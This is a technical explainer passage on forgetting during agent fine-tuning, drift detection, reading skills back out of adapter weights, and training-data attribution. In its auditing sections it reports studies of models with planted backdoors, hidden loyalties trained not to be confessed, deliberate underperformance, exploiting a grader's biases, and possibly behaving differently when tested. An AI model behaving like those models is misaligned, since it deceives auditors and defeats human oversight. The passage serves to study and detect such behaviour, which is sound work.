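The results for robots are very different. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (March 2026) trained models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. The models learned simulated tasks one after another through reinforcement learning with adapters, without any measures against forgetting. Success on earlier tasks fell by less than 2 percentage points on average, and on one benchmark it rose by 2.4 points. Reordering the tasks, changing the camera position and switching to other robot models made little difference.

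Hu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning raised forgetting from 0.3 to 78.7 points, and training all the weights instead of an adapter raised it to 40.9. With a small model of 12 million parameters, forgetting was 11.4 points, but this understates the damage because that model's success rate fell 53.7 points from its start, to 13.1%.

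Their explanation for the effect of reinforcement learning is that it trains on the model's own attempts, so it mostly makes existing behavior more or less likely. Supervised training pushes the model toward the example answer, however unlikely that answer was before. For the effect of size, they use a standard approximation. If training changes the weights by Δ, the loss on what the model already knew rises by about

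½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F measures how sensitive the old behavior is to each weight. A large change does little harm if it falls on weights that the old behavior hardly uses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sensitivity in the direction of the new training was 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one.

Reinforcement learning, adapters and a large pretrained model can't be the whole explanation. Qiu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter pretrained model, trained adapters in their main experiments, and still saw success fall to zero in six steps with GRPO. Several other differences probably matter:

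- Hu and colleagues' models could already do some of the tasks before training, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on. They started at 56% to 83% on the three main benchmarks, and even a model that started at about 19% on a harder one forgot almost nothing. The untrained model in TaskBench got nothing right in four of the five families, even with the skill names. When Qiu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning alone, every attempt in a group earned the same reward, so training had nothing to reinforce. A first round of supervised training solved that problem but didn't prevent forgetting.
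- The robot's instruction always states the task. In TaskBench, the model has to recall an identifier that appears nowhere in the request. Supplying the name kept most of the old success at the moment of collapse, so this may account for the sudden drop, but success with the name eroded afterwards as well.
- All the robot tasks use the same kinds of movement, whereas each TaskBench family has its own identifiers. By Palit and colleagues' account, new answers concentrated in one region are what hide the old ones.

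The results in *ACLArena* partly support the idea that supervised training does the most damage. Supervised training changed the weights 3 to 7 times as much as reinforcement learning, and the last stage, which used only reinforcement learning, lowered e-commerce performance by only 4.4 points. But the search stage also began with supervised training, and mathematics performance barely fell.

No study has separated these causes. If the shop improves its agent by reinforcement learning on more customer conversations of the same kind, it is closer to the robot case. If it uses supervised fine-tuning to add a skill with new tools and new names, it is closer to TaskBench and should expect the refund skill to get worse. The refund records would be the same in both cases.

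### What keeps an old skill working

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new. Qiu and colleagues kept 100 examples from each earlier family and trained on them alongside the new ones. After training on all five families, average success was 69.32% in one order and 66.42% in another. Replay gives the shop another reason to archive its refund conversations, but it also makes a customer's request to delete one harder to honor, because the conversation may enter the weights again with each new skill.

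Qiu and colleagues' alternative, Factorized Skill Memory, needs no old conversations. It trains a new adapter for each family and then freezes it. A small program called a router reads each request and selects an adapter, using statistics about the words in earlier requests. Average success was 66.33% and 65.58% in the two orders, and the five adapters together added less than 1% to the model's size. Another method that gives each stage its own adapter averaged about 52%. Three methods that restrict new training to protect old skills scored between 8.98% and 15.79%, with zero on every earlier family.

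Freezing an adapter helps record-keeping because its hash never changes and old tests of it remain valid. The router, however, changes every time the shop adds a skill. It chose the right adapter 93.38% of the time, and its mistakes were unevenly distributed. Success on the retrieval family was 75.60% when the researchers selected the adapter and 59.64% when the router did. An auditor who tested only the frozen refund adapter could therefore misjudge the agent even if the test results were accurate. The software also attaches only one adapter per request, so a request for a refund on a late delivery may use only one of the two skills it needs.

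Wang and colleagues compared remedies for a model that had already forgotten. Some start from the model at the end of the four stages, some reuse the checkpoints saved along the way, and others train specialists for each task.

| Remedy | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Distillation from the saved checkpoints | 21.25 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
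| Supervised training on specialists' trajectories | 22.29 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Averaging the checkpoints' weights | 14.79 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| A frozen model with a routed adapter per task | 21.04 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Routed adapters performed best overall. Routing was easier than in TaskBench because the agent's tools and standing instructions reveal which environment it is in. With remedies that keep everything in one set of weights, repairing one skill tended to damage another. In a separate experiment, distilling from the search checkpoint alone brought search back to 48.4 but cut e-commerce from 34.0 to 15.8. The shop should therefore retest every skill after a repair, including the ones it didn't mean to change.

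A newer method restricts which parts of the weights can change. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, break each table of weights into a sum of simple patterns ranked by strength. They allow training to change only the weakest 1%, on the theory that the strongest patterns carry most of what the model already knows. Where ordinary training would change the table by ΔW, their method applies

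(I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ),

where I is the identity matrix and U and V hold the output and input directions of the strong patterns. The multiplication removes any part of the change that would touch them. On science questions, ordinary supervised fine-tuning cost models of various sizes 30 to 40 points on general tests. With the restriction, models with at least 8 billion parameters stayed within about 1 point of where they started, and they still learned the new material. When Chavan and colleagues trained models on two or three subjects in sequence, each skill held its level through the later stages.

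The restriction also made a model less likely to cite a "reference solution" that its prompt never contained, an error similar to that of the agents that cited an absent skill guide. The tests mostly involved answering questions in fields such as medicine and finance, so they don't show whether a model would retain a ten-instruction procedure equally well.

### Drift in behavior that nobody meant to change

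Further training can also change behavior that no skill document covers, such as whether the agent refuses dangerous requests. In a similar case at OpenAI, a habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the setting where training had rewarded it. Small shifts like these are hard to tell from noise, because a model's answers vary and the model that grades them makes mistakes.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Kaplan calibrates a method for detecting drift by testing it on drift of known strength. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as accepting correction or declining power that a task doesn't require. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% and keeping the rest correct. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so any difference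 from the 0% version came from the harmful answers.

The main test has 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, 30 about accepting oversight, and 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers. Kaplan first asked every model the same questions twice. Any difference between the two rounds is noise, and it was typically about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

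The smallest drift that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary from one sample to another. On self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a Qwen model that reasons before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for a Llama model. On harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

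| Change in aligned self-interest answers, in points | 25% harmful | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The Qwen rows compare the same weights with reasoning on and off. At the 75% harmful dose, testing with reasoning on detects no drop, while testing with it off detects a drop of 30.4 points. Measurements of the model's activations also showed that most of the change had already happened at that dose. About 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off in the middle, hid roughly four-fifths of the drift. Kaplan found no sign that the model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then concealed it. One possible explanation is that the medical examples contained no reasoning,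 so training mainly changed how the model answers directly. A shop that tests its agent with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money would be running an untested configuration.

Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone also lowered the rate at which models refused harmful requests, by 19 points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, and the Llama drop is about the smallest the test can reliably detect. But if the results hold up, a shop could train only on well-behaved delivery conversations, log every step correctly, and still end up with an agent that is easier to misuse.

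A single combined score can hide changes in individual dispositions. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the model trained only on harmful advice showed no detectable change overall, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Kaplan's study covers only two small models, with mostly one training run per dose. Judges also rated its questions as very obviously a test, so a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test could still pass.

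To use the method, the shop would compare its agent before and after the delivery training, with reasoning on and off, and ask every question twice to measure the noise. It would need at least one more training run, on the same amount of data but without the questionable part, to separate the effect of that part from the effect of fine-tuning in general. With 30 questions, the shop could find "no drift" in the noisier settings even if the agent had changed by 5 points. Kaplan estimates that detecting a change that small would take 50 to 140 questions for each disposition.

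## Can the skill document be recovered from the weights?

A compliance officer who tests the refund agent against its document can check only the ten instructions in it. Those tests could miss an unwritten habit the agent also learned, such as splitting large refunds into two payments. If somebody could reconstruct the document from the weights without seeing the shop's copy, the officer could compare the two texts. The agent may never have learned an instruction that is missing from the reconstruction, and an extra instruction may be an unwritten habit. These differences are weaker evidence if the reconstruction is inaccurate.

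In November 2026, Swadha and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether a skill document can be recovered from the weights. They tried to recover whole documents and measured how much of each one they recovered, whereas earlier methods for reading adapters produced labels, scores or short answers.

### Recitation and behavioral adapters

Whether the weights contain the document's text depends on the training. Swadha and colleagues made recitation adapters by training them to print a skill document after a trigger. The document's words were the training target, so recovering the document means extracting those words. The team made behavioral adapters in much the same way as Zhang and Qi, training each one on the base model's guided answers to about 240 requests. Recovering a document from a behavioral adapter, such as the shop's refund adapter, means inferring the rules from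 their effects.

A third set of adapters came from the LatentSkill compiler. The compiler's first round of training taught it to store a document's text, so these adapters are closer to recitation adapters.

### Scoring a recovered document

Word overlap is a poor measure of recovery because generic text shares many words with any skill document. Swadha and colleagues instead made a fixed list of each original's key instructions before testing any method. A judge model then marked each instruction as fully stated, partly stated, missing or contradicted in the recovered text. Coverage gives half credit for partial matches:

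coverage = (full + ½ × partial) / all instructions.

If a recovered refund document fully states four of the ten instructions and partly states two, its coverage is 50%. Missing and contradicted instructions both score zero, although an auditor would care a great deal whether the recovered text omits the supervisor rule or puts the limit at $300.

Coverage also doesn't measure what a recovered document adds, so they reported the share of its statements that the original doesn't support. They also ran each trained reader on an adapter made from a different skill. This control is needed because a language model could write "ask for the order number" from general knowledge of refund procedures, without learning anything from the adapter. It would then write the same line with any other adapter attached.

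The absolute scores are uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 272 of 485 verdicts and scored every method 7 to 21 points higher. Both judges ranked the same methods highest.

### Three trained readers

Swadha and colleagues tested three ways of getting text out of an adapter:

- The soft-prompt writer treats the adapter as data. A network converts all its numbers into a block of vectors, and a language model learns to write the document from them.
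- The instruction writer looks up the words that the adapter's numbers point to. Any two adapters are mostly alike, so the program first subtracts what they have in common, which leaves about 12% of the total. It then passes the strongest remaining directions through the model's output layer, which normally turns internal activations into words. It also retrieves similar instructions from a bank of about 209,000 lines, and a language model writes the document from the words and lines.
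- The Executing Writer runs the adapter. Its developers attach the adapter to its frozen base model and train a small second adapter on top, which gets the combined model to write out the document. One version sees only the adapter, and the other also gets the retrieved words and lines.

The table gives results for 37 skills that the readers had not seen in training, using the LatentSkill adapters and the stricter judge. The first row is a baseline that picks the most similar document from the training set.

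| Method | Coverage | Coverage with the wrong adapter | Statements the original doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training document | 26.9% | not applicable | 66% |
| Soft-prompt writer | 22.7% | 22.5% | 55% |
| Instruction writer | 22.3% | 1.6% | 54% |
| Executing Writer, adapter only | 38.7% | 1.5% | 39% |
| Executing Writer, adapter and retrieved text | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39% |

The soft-prompt writer did as well with the wrong adapter as with the right one, so it was making almost no use of the adapter. To measure this more finely, Swadha and colleagues compared the probability that a reader gives the true document s when it has the right adapter and when it has a wrong one:

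gap = [log p(s | right adapter) − log p(s | wrong adapter)] / length of s.

For a 1,000-token document, the soft-prompt writer's gap amounted to about one bit, less than the 13.4 bits needed to identify one of the 11,000 training skills. The Executing Writer's gap amounted to more than 5,000 bits when compared with a wrong adapter, and about 2,000 when compared with no adapter.

An adapter affects a model's output only by multiplying the activations that reach it. A program that reads only the adapter's weights therefore has to learn what the rest of the network would do with them. The Executing Writer uses the network itself to do that calculation.

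The weights alone show which skill an adapter holds. A program that read summaries of the weights picked the right document for all 37 adapters from 237 candidates. A simpler score, based on the words the adapter points to, distinguished an adapter's own document from the most similar other one with an accuracy of 0.905, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The shop could use such a check to catch a wrong document filed with an adapter. It wouldn't detect a change from $200 to $300, because both versions are about refunds.

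The 39% of statements that were unsupported is the most important figure for finding unrecorded habits. If the recovered document contains a rule that isn't in the shop's copy, the writer may well have invented it, so an officer should treat the rule as something to test on the agent.

### Good recovery from recitation adapters, almost none from behavioral ones

Swadha and colleagues applied the Executing Writer, without retraining it, to recitation adapters for 41 skills from SkillsBench, a public benchmark that they didn't write. The Writer recovered 80% to 84% of the prose instructions at rank 16 and 90% to 93% at rank 64. With the documents recovered from the rank-64 adapters in its prompt, the base model improved 85% to 91% as much as it did with the originals. A company that releases such an adapter therefore reveals the procedure even if it keeps the document secret.

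Behavioral adapters for the same 41 skills yielded 1% to 2% of the prose. The wrong-adapter control yielded more, 8.3%, where some boilerplate common to many of these documents counts as recovered text.

The adapters had learned a good deal, however. On 323 tasks that depend on the skills, the base model scored 55.5% with no help and 77.0% with the original document in its prompt. With a rank-16 behavioral adapter and no document, it scored 68.0%, which is 58% of the document's gain. A rank-64 adapter gave 47% of the gain, but the documents the writers produced from the rank-64 adapters gave between −4% and 1%. So a shop's agent could follow much of its refund procedure even though the document recovered from its adapter is useless.

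This is partly because the writers had trained only on adapters that store text. Swadha and colleagues also trained a writer on 45 behavioral adapters, using a smaller model. It reached about 7% coverage on eight new skills, compared with 1.2% with the wrong adapter, but the difference could be due to chance. The writer memorized its training documents, and on new skills it tended to name the right field but miss the details. They suggest trying several hundred behavioral adapters.

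### An agent that compares the two models

For behavioral adapters, Swadha and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They gave a Claude agent a tool for running the base model with and without the adapter. The agent can run both models on the same game to find the first step where their actions differ, or describe a situation and get each model's next action. From these differences, the agent writes a skill document of up to about 800 words. It receives no information about task success, and its only score is how often the base model, with the draft in its prompt, chooses the same action as the adapted model.

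The main test was ALFWorld, the household game. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 25.4% of 134 unseen games by itself and 81.3% with an adapter trained on expert games. With the agent's document in its prompt instead, it won 58.1%, and the share of the adapter's gain that the document recovered is

(58.1 − 25.4) / (81.3 − 25.4) = 58%.

In a longer version, a stronger agent saw how often its drafts led to wins in practice games and revised them over five rounds. Its documents recovered 71% of the gain.

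But an agent in the same loop with no adapter recovered 75%. The adapter had learned to play a household game competently, which a capable agent can work out how to do from the task and the score. Even in the version without rewards, an agent that compared the base model with an adapter for an unrelated task wrote documents that recovered 48%.

The adapter mattered when nobody could have guessed what it had learned. In one task, the model must convert a command for Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, into a configuration file that follows arbitrary conventions, such as a fixed project name. In another, it sorts support tickets by an arbitrary rule. The table shows the base model's score with a document written from the right adapter and with one written from a control. The control was an unrelated adapter, except in the last row, where there was none.

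| Task | What the adapter had learned | Right adapter | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker files | Arbitrary conventions | 0.212 | 0.000 |
| Ticket sorting | An arbitrary rule | 0.873 | 0.645 |
| Fee calculation | A rule for arithmetic | 0.467 | 0.394 |
| House format | A style the agent could infer | 0.908 | 0.893 |
| ALFWorld, one session | Competent play | 0.581 | 0.521 |
| ALFWorld, five rounds | Competent play | 0.653 | 0.673 |

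Only the differences for Docker and ticket sorting are clearly larger than chance.

Swadha and colleagues then planted arbitrary rules in ALFWorld. They trained one adapter to check its inventory just before the winning move, and another to look around right after first picking something up. Agents that compared the models stated the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the other adapter's rule. Two agents read ten recorded games containing the inventory step instead of running the adapter, and both missed the step.

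When the base model received these documents, it won while following the rule in only 0.5% of games for one rule and 5.3% for the other. These rates are weak evidence of the quality of the reading, because the model mostly ignored the rules even when the researchers stated them directly. The fee task has the same problem. Claude Haiku, a stronger model, scored 0.958 with a document like the ones with which the small model scored below 0.5. For an audit, a person must be able to read the rule, and whether a small model can follow it matters much less.

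### Recovering the $200 limit

The refund document contains both guessable and arbitrary instructions. Finding the order-number rule in a recovered document is weak evidence that the adapter learned it, since the agent that wrote the document could have guessed it. The $200 limit is arbitrary, so if an agent compares the two models and writes down $200, and agents given an unrelated adapter never do, the number almost certainly came from the refund adapter.

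Recovering the exact number in a rule is harder than noticing that the rule exists. In the Docker study, documents written from the adapter did nearly as well as the adapter itself on logging options (0.38 against 0.40) but much worse on health checks, which involve numbers and structured fields (0.08 against 0.70). The comparing agent also sees only the cases it tries, so it can't discover the refund rule if it tries only small refunds.

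Once the agent suspects a limit, it can find the amount by repeatedly halving the range, so it might try $500, then $250, then $125. Ten trials are enough to find a limit between $0 and $1,000 to the nearest dollar, because ten halvings distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The trained agent may be inconsistent near the limit, so each amount needs several attempts. This method works only for conditions the agent thinks to vary. If the adapter had learned to skip the supervisor for customers who mention a lawyer, the agent would also have to test requests that mention one.

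The shop can make the search easier by supplying its own records. Goel and colleagues, who developed one of the readers described below, point out in a LessWrong post about their method that questions about a weight change are easier to answer with the training data, as when a company audits its own model. But the result is no longer independent of those records. A shop that wants an independent check should have the agent write its document first, then compare it with the file.

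### Readers that describe a weight change in words

Other researchers train a model to report how fine-tuning changed it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small adapters, each of which made a model bring up a different hidden topic only after a secret code. They trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these, so that a model with both this adapter and a topic adapter attached would answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the extra adapter.

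Diff Interpretation Tuning did not generalize from one kind of change to another. The reader trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarizing news stories that other adapters had learned, while a reader trained on news scored 4.22. Goel and colleagues also trained readers to report the secret code instead of the topic, and these got it right in 0 of 100 cases on each of five models. They suggest that stating what a model does may be easier than working backward to the condition that triggers it. For the refund agent, a reader might report "sends some refunds to a supervisor" without identifying which ones.

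Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a much wider range of behaviors, including backdoors and deliberate underperformance. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models released by Anthropic. The models have hidden behaviors of 14 kinds, such as secret political loyalties, and were trained not to confess them. An investigating agent makes ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded 59% of the time with an introspection adapter and 53% with the next best tool. However, the adapters often reported behaviors from their own training that the model being tested didn't have.

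In *LoRAcles*, De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) feed the adapter's weights into a language model, which then answers questions about them without running the adapted model. The same approach failed for the soft-prompt writer, but they use up to 100,000 training adapters instead of 11,000, and shorter answers. Their best results on AuditBench beat earlier tools, though they warn that the models reading the weights hallucinate and describe only the most prominent changes.

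The numbers depend heavily on scoring. ceselder's Hugging Face page *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k* reports that, for a version trained on 11,000 adapters with different personas, at least one answer matched the hidden behavior for 72.8% of AuditBench models. The figure was 33.3% on a set of less familiar models, and the reader missed a model with emergent misalignment. Another of the project's pages, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, reports a peak of 48.2% for a different version, scored against the benchmark's exact descriptions, and warns that loose paraphrases inflate scores by 1.3 to 2.5 times.

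A third page, *LoRAcle*, describes a reader for a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The reader recovers topics reliably but sometimes attaches the wrong name to a fact. A shop should expect it to sometimes get dollar amounts wrong too, and those are the kind of detail an auditor wants.

### Readers that don't produce text

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the main directions of a weight change. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and break the difference into simple patterns ranked by strength:

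ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which training changed the model's activations, and σ is its strength. The WeightWatch program monitors the 20 strongest directions in each of two tables per layer while the model runs, and flags any activation that lines up with one of them unusually strongly or weakly. On models with planted backdoors, it flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to a secret trigger, with false alarms on under 1% of ordinary requests. On models trained to forget a topic, it flagged 36% to 95% of questions about that topic.

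WeightWatch doesn't need the training data, and it could alert the shop when the agent shows a rare behavior that fine-tuning introduced. The alert wouldn't identify the rule behind that behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan used the method to find some themes in commercial models' training, including a focus on emoji and on prompts for the image generator Midjourney, but a list of themes is much less detailed than a procedure.

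Comparing the two models' activations gives a similar clue. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple tools applied to these differences reveal what field a narrowly trained model specialized in. Swadha and colleagues used the same idea on their planted ALFWorld rules. After they subtracted what three adapters had in common, "inventory" ranked first at one layer for the adapter with the inventory rule, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. They chose the layer after seeing the results, so someone who didn't know the rule might not have found it.

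### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the agent what its rules are. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes a January 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuned models can describe behaviors they learned from examples, without being trained to describe themselves. The later study found that an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, is enough to produce this effect, and that the effect is specific to the field the model was trained in.

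Newer tests are less encouraging for rules like the refund limit. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write recipes without five common ingredients, such as garlic and butter, using example recipes that never mentioned a ban. The share of the model's recipes that left out all five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked it to list the ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. With reinforcement learning instead of examples, the figure was 0.07. Adding 20 examples in which the model stated its ban didn't help.

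The same model was much better at answering questions about specific cases. Agarwal asked which ingredients it would use in a particular dish, and its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. An auditor would probably learn more from "What would you do with a $450 refund?" than from "What are your rules on refunds?", though watching the agent handle a refund is better still.

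Even a model's specific predictions about its own behavior may depend little on self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things like give in to a user who wrongly insists they made a mistake, then compared the answers with the models' measured behavior on nine tests. The correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them how "capable AI agents in general" would behave gave 0.28. The models also described themselves more favorably than they described AI agents in general. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model on records of its own behavior, the training also changed that behavior, so the model's self-description was partly out of date, as a skill document can be.

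Models may be able to report broad traits more easily than whole procedures. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that rated themselves as more harmful after harmful training and less harmful after corrective training. The pattern was strong for models trained on trivia and weak for models trained on code. The evidence that a model can report a whole procedure is poor. Swadha and colleagues asked the adapted ALFWorld model to write its own skill document, and the base model won 14.9% of games with it, fewer than with no document.

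### Why most readers need the base model

An adapter works properly only on its own base model, so the Executing Writer and the comparing agent both have to run that model. The readers that describe a weight change in words were trained for a single base model, and according to ceselder's project, its readings don't transfer to other base models. WeightWatch needs the base model for its subtraction. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it directly to the fine-tuned weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

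*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because it reads an adapter without running any model. Infinitely many pairs of tables B and A give the same product BA, so *W2T* first converts each adapter to one standard form. It then predicts the adapter's category and performance, but it doesn't recover instructions.

Adapters don't always match the base model that a user expects. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that two of four public adapters considered for version 0.3 of a Mistral model declared an earlier version as their base. A check on the size of the weight change alone would have passed both. A shop that wants to read its refund adapter later should archive the base model's weights, or at least make sure it can still get the version whose hash is in its log.

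### After several skills share one set of weights

If the shop merges only the refund adapter into the main weights and keeps the base model, it loses nothing. Subtracting the base weights gives back the product BA, apart from rounding, and a reader can work on that. If the shop also merges a delivery adapter, the subtraction gives

W(merged) − W(base) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

The combined weight change from two skills is a single table of numbers. Infinitely many pairs of tables add up to it, so the sum alone doesn't show which part came from which skill.

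Size also matters, because WeightWatch follows the strongest directions and the LoRAcles describe the most prominent changes. The four adapters in *Audit Before You Merge* had total sizes of 16.6 for mathematics, 1.7 for code, 1.6 for medicine and 1.1 for general language tasks. If they were simply added together, most of the strongest directions would come from the mathematics adapter. A small refund skill merged with a large skill could be missing from either method's output while still affecting payments.

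Nobody seems to have tested these readers on several merged skill documents. The closest evidence comes from Shenoy and colleagues, who examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit an automated grader's biases in 52 ways. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of these behaviors with their introspection adapter and 2 without it. It never stated the aim behind all 52, which was to get high scores from the grader. The adapter had been trained on models with one behavior to report. An agent with five merged skills of ten instructions each would have 50 rules, about as many as this model had behaviors.

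If the shop merges the refund skill and then trains a new introspection adapter on the merged model to read skills added later, the refund skill can also become part of the adapter's baseline, which may make it harder to recover. Shenoy and colleagues tested something similar with two hidden behaviors. The model reported the behaviors in 22% and 26% of its answers when they were added after the adapter was trained, but in 8% and 10% when they were already present during the adapter's training.

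The shop can avoid most of this by keeping each adapter file and its base model after merging. If it trains skills directly into the main weights, it can save a checkpoint before and after adding each one. The difference between those two checkpoints contains only what changed during that stage, including any damage to earlier skills.

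## How does training-data attribution work?

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given behavior. Researchers say a set of examples contributed to a behavior if the behavior would have been weaker in a model trained the same way without them. Even a perfect reading of the refund adapter would show only what the agent learned, for example that it lets some large refunds through without a supervisor. To fix the problem, the shop also needs to know which conversations taught it that.

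### Leave-out retraining

The direct test is to train that other model. If D is the training data, S the suspected examples and b the strength of the behavior in the resulting model, the effect of S is

effect(S) = b(trained on D) − b(trained on D without S).

Suppose ten of the shop's training conversations show a large refund going through without a supervisor. An agent trained on everything skips the supervisor in 30 of 100 test refunds, and an agent trained without those ten conversations skips it in 12, so the effect of those ten is 18 percentage points. Chance could account for part of that gap. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes reducing this noise by averaging over several retraining runs with different random seeds. The shop should also retrain without ten random conversations, as Nautiyal did in a reinforcement-learning experiment, to check that the drop doesn't come just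 from training on less data.

Attribution can also leave out a whole type of behavior. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) recorded a trained agent controlling simulated robots, cut the recordings into 20-step pieces and grouped similar pieces. It then trained a small imitator on all the pieces, and another for each group with that group left out. A group's influence on a score such as speed is (R − R′)/R, where R is the full imitator's score and R′ is the score of the imitator trained without that group. This shows which types of behavior matter to the agent's performance, but not where the agent learned them, because the recordings came from the agent and not from its training data.

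Retraining without a suspected example can confirm that it mattered, but searching the whole training set this way takes too long. With 10,000 conversations and an hour per training run, leaving out each conversation once would take about 14 months, or almost six years with five seeds. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested only 50 single removals from a training set of 1,024 examples, and with 50 seeds per removal they still needed more than 2,500 training runs.

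Removing examples one at a time can also miss the cause. If forty conversations all teach the agent to skip the supervisor, it will probably still learn the habit if any one of them is removed, so each single removal has an effect near zero even though removing all forty would have a large one. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) notes that each example contributes less as the training set grows, so in a large dataset the effect of a single example can be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

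### Comparing gradients

The methods that need less compute all use gradients to estimate these effects without retraining. The gradient g_z of a training example z is a list with one number per weight, which is the rate at which the loss on z rises as that weight increases. Training on z moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction, by −η g_z, where η is the learning rate.

The behavior under investigation also needs a gradient. An auditor can take the conversation that ended in the $450 refund and compute the loss on the tokens of the payment call alone. Researchers call this the query, q, and its gradient is g_q. After one training step on z, the loss on the query changes by about

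−η (g_q · g_z).

The dot product g_q · g_z multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the step on z made the $450 payment more likely.

A query about a single payment is narrow when the auditor cares about a general habit. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library of attribution methods, describes a broader query. The auditor generates several responses to the same prompt, has a judge model score how strongly each one shows the behavior, and weights the responses' gradients by those scores.

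### TracIn

TracIn adds up the gradient products over the checkpoints that the developer saved during training:

TracIn(z, q) = η₁ g_q(θ₁) · g_z(θ₁) + η₂ g_q(θ₂) · g_z(θ₂) + …

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights at the first and second checkpoints, η₁ and η₂ are the learning rates at those times, and g_z(θ₁) is the gradient of z computed with the weights θ₁.

Using several checkpoints matters because an example's gradient shrinks almost to zero once the model has learned it. If the agent learned early in training to skip the supervisor, the conversations that taught it this may have gradients near zero in the finished model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, suspect this is why they had more trouble tracing very common facts from a final checkpoint.

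However, TracIn treats each training step separately. An early conversation also changes the weights that all later training starts from, and TracIn's sum leaves out that indirect effect.

### Influence functions

Influence functions use only the finished model and treat its weights as a minimum of the training loss. Removing one of n training examples shifts that minimum by about (1/n) H⁻¹ g_z, where H is the Hessian of the training loss and g_z is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, both computed at the finished model's weights.

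H is the Hessian, a square table that describes the valley's curvature. The number in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j increases. Its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the lowest point move far in flat directions and little in steep ones. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. Researchers usually drop the constant 1/n, which leaves

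influence(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

The ᵀ transposes the query's gradient so that the multiplication gives a single number. A positive score means that the model would give the $450 payment a lower probability if z had been missing from the training data.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula requires a model trained to a minimum of its loss, where the loss rises in every direction. Developers rarely train a language model that far, and its loss may still slope downward in some directions. The usual fix adds a small constant to the curvature, but the result is then not quite an estimate of leave-one-out retraining.

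The Hessian is also enormous. For an adapter with 6 million numbers, such as Zhang and Qi's, it would have 36 trillion entries and take up 144 terabytes at four bytes each. K-FAC, a common approximation, handles each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. EK-FAC refines K-FAC with another pass over the training data.

### TRAK

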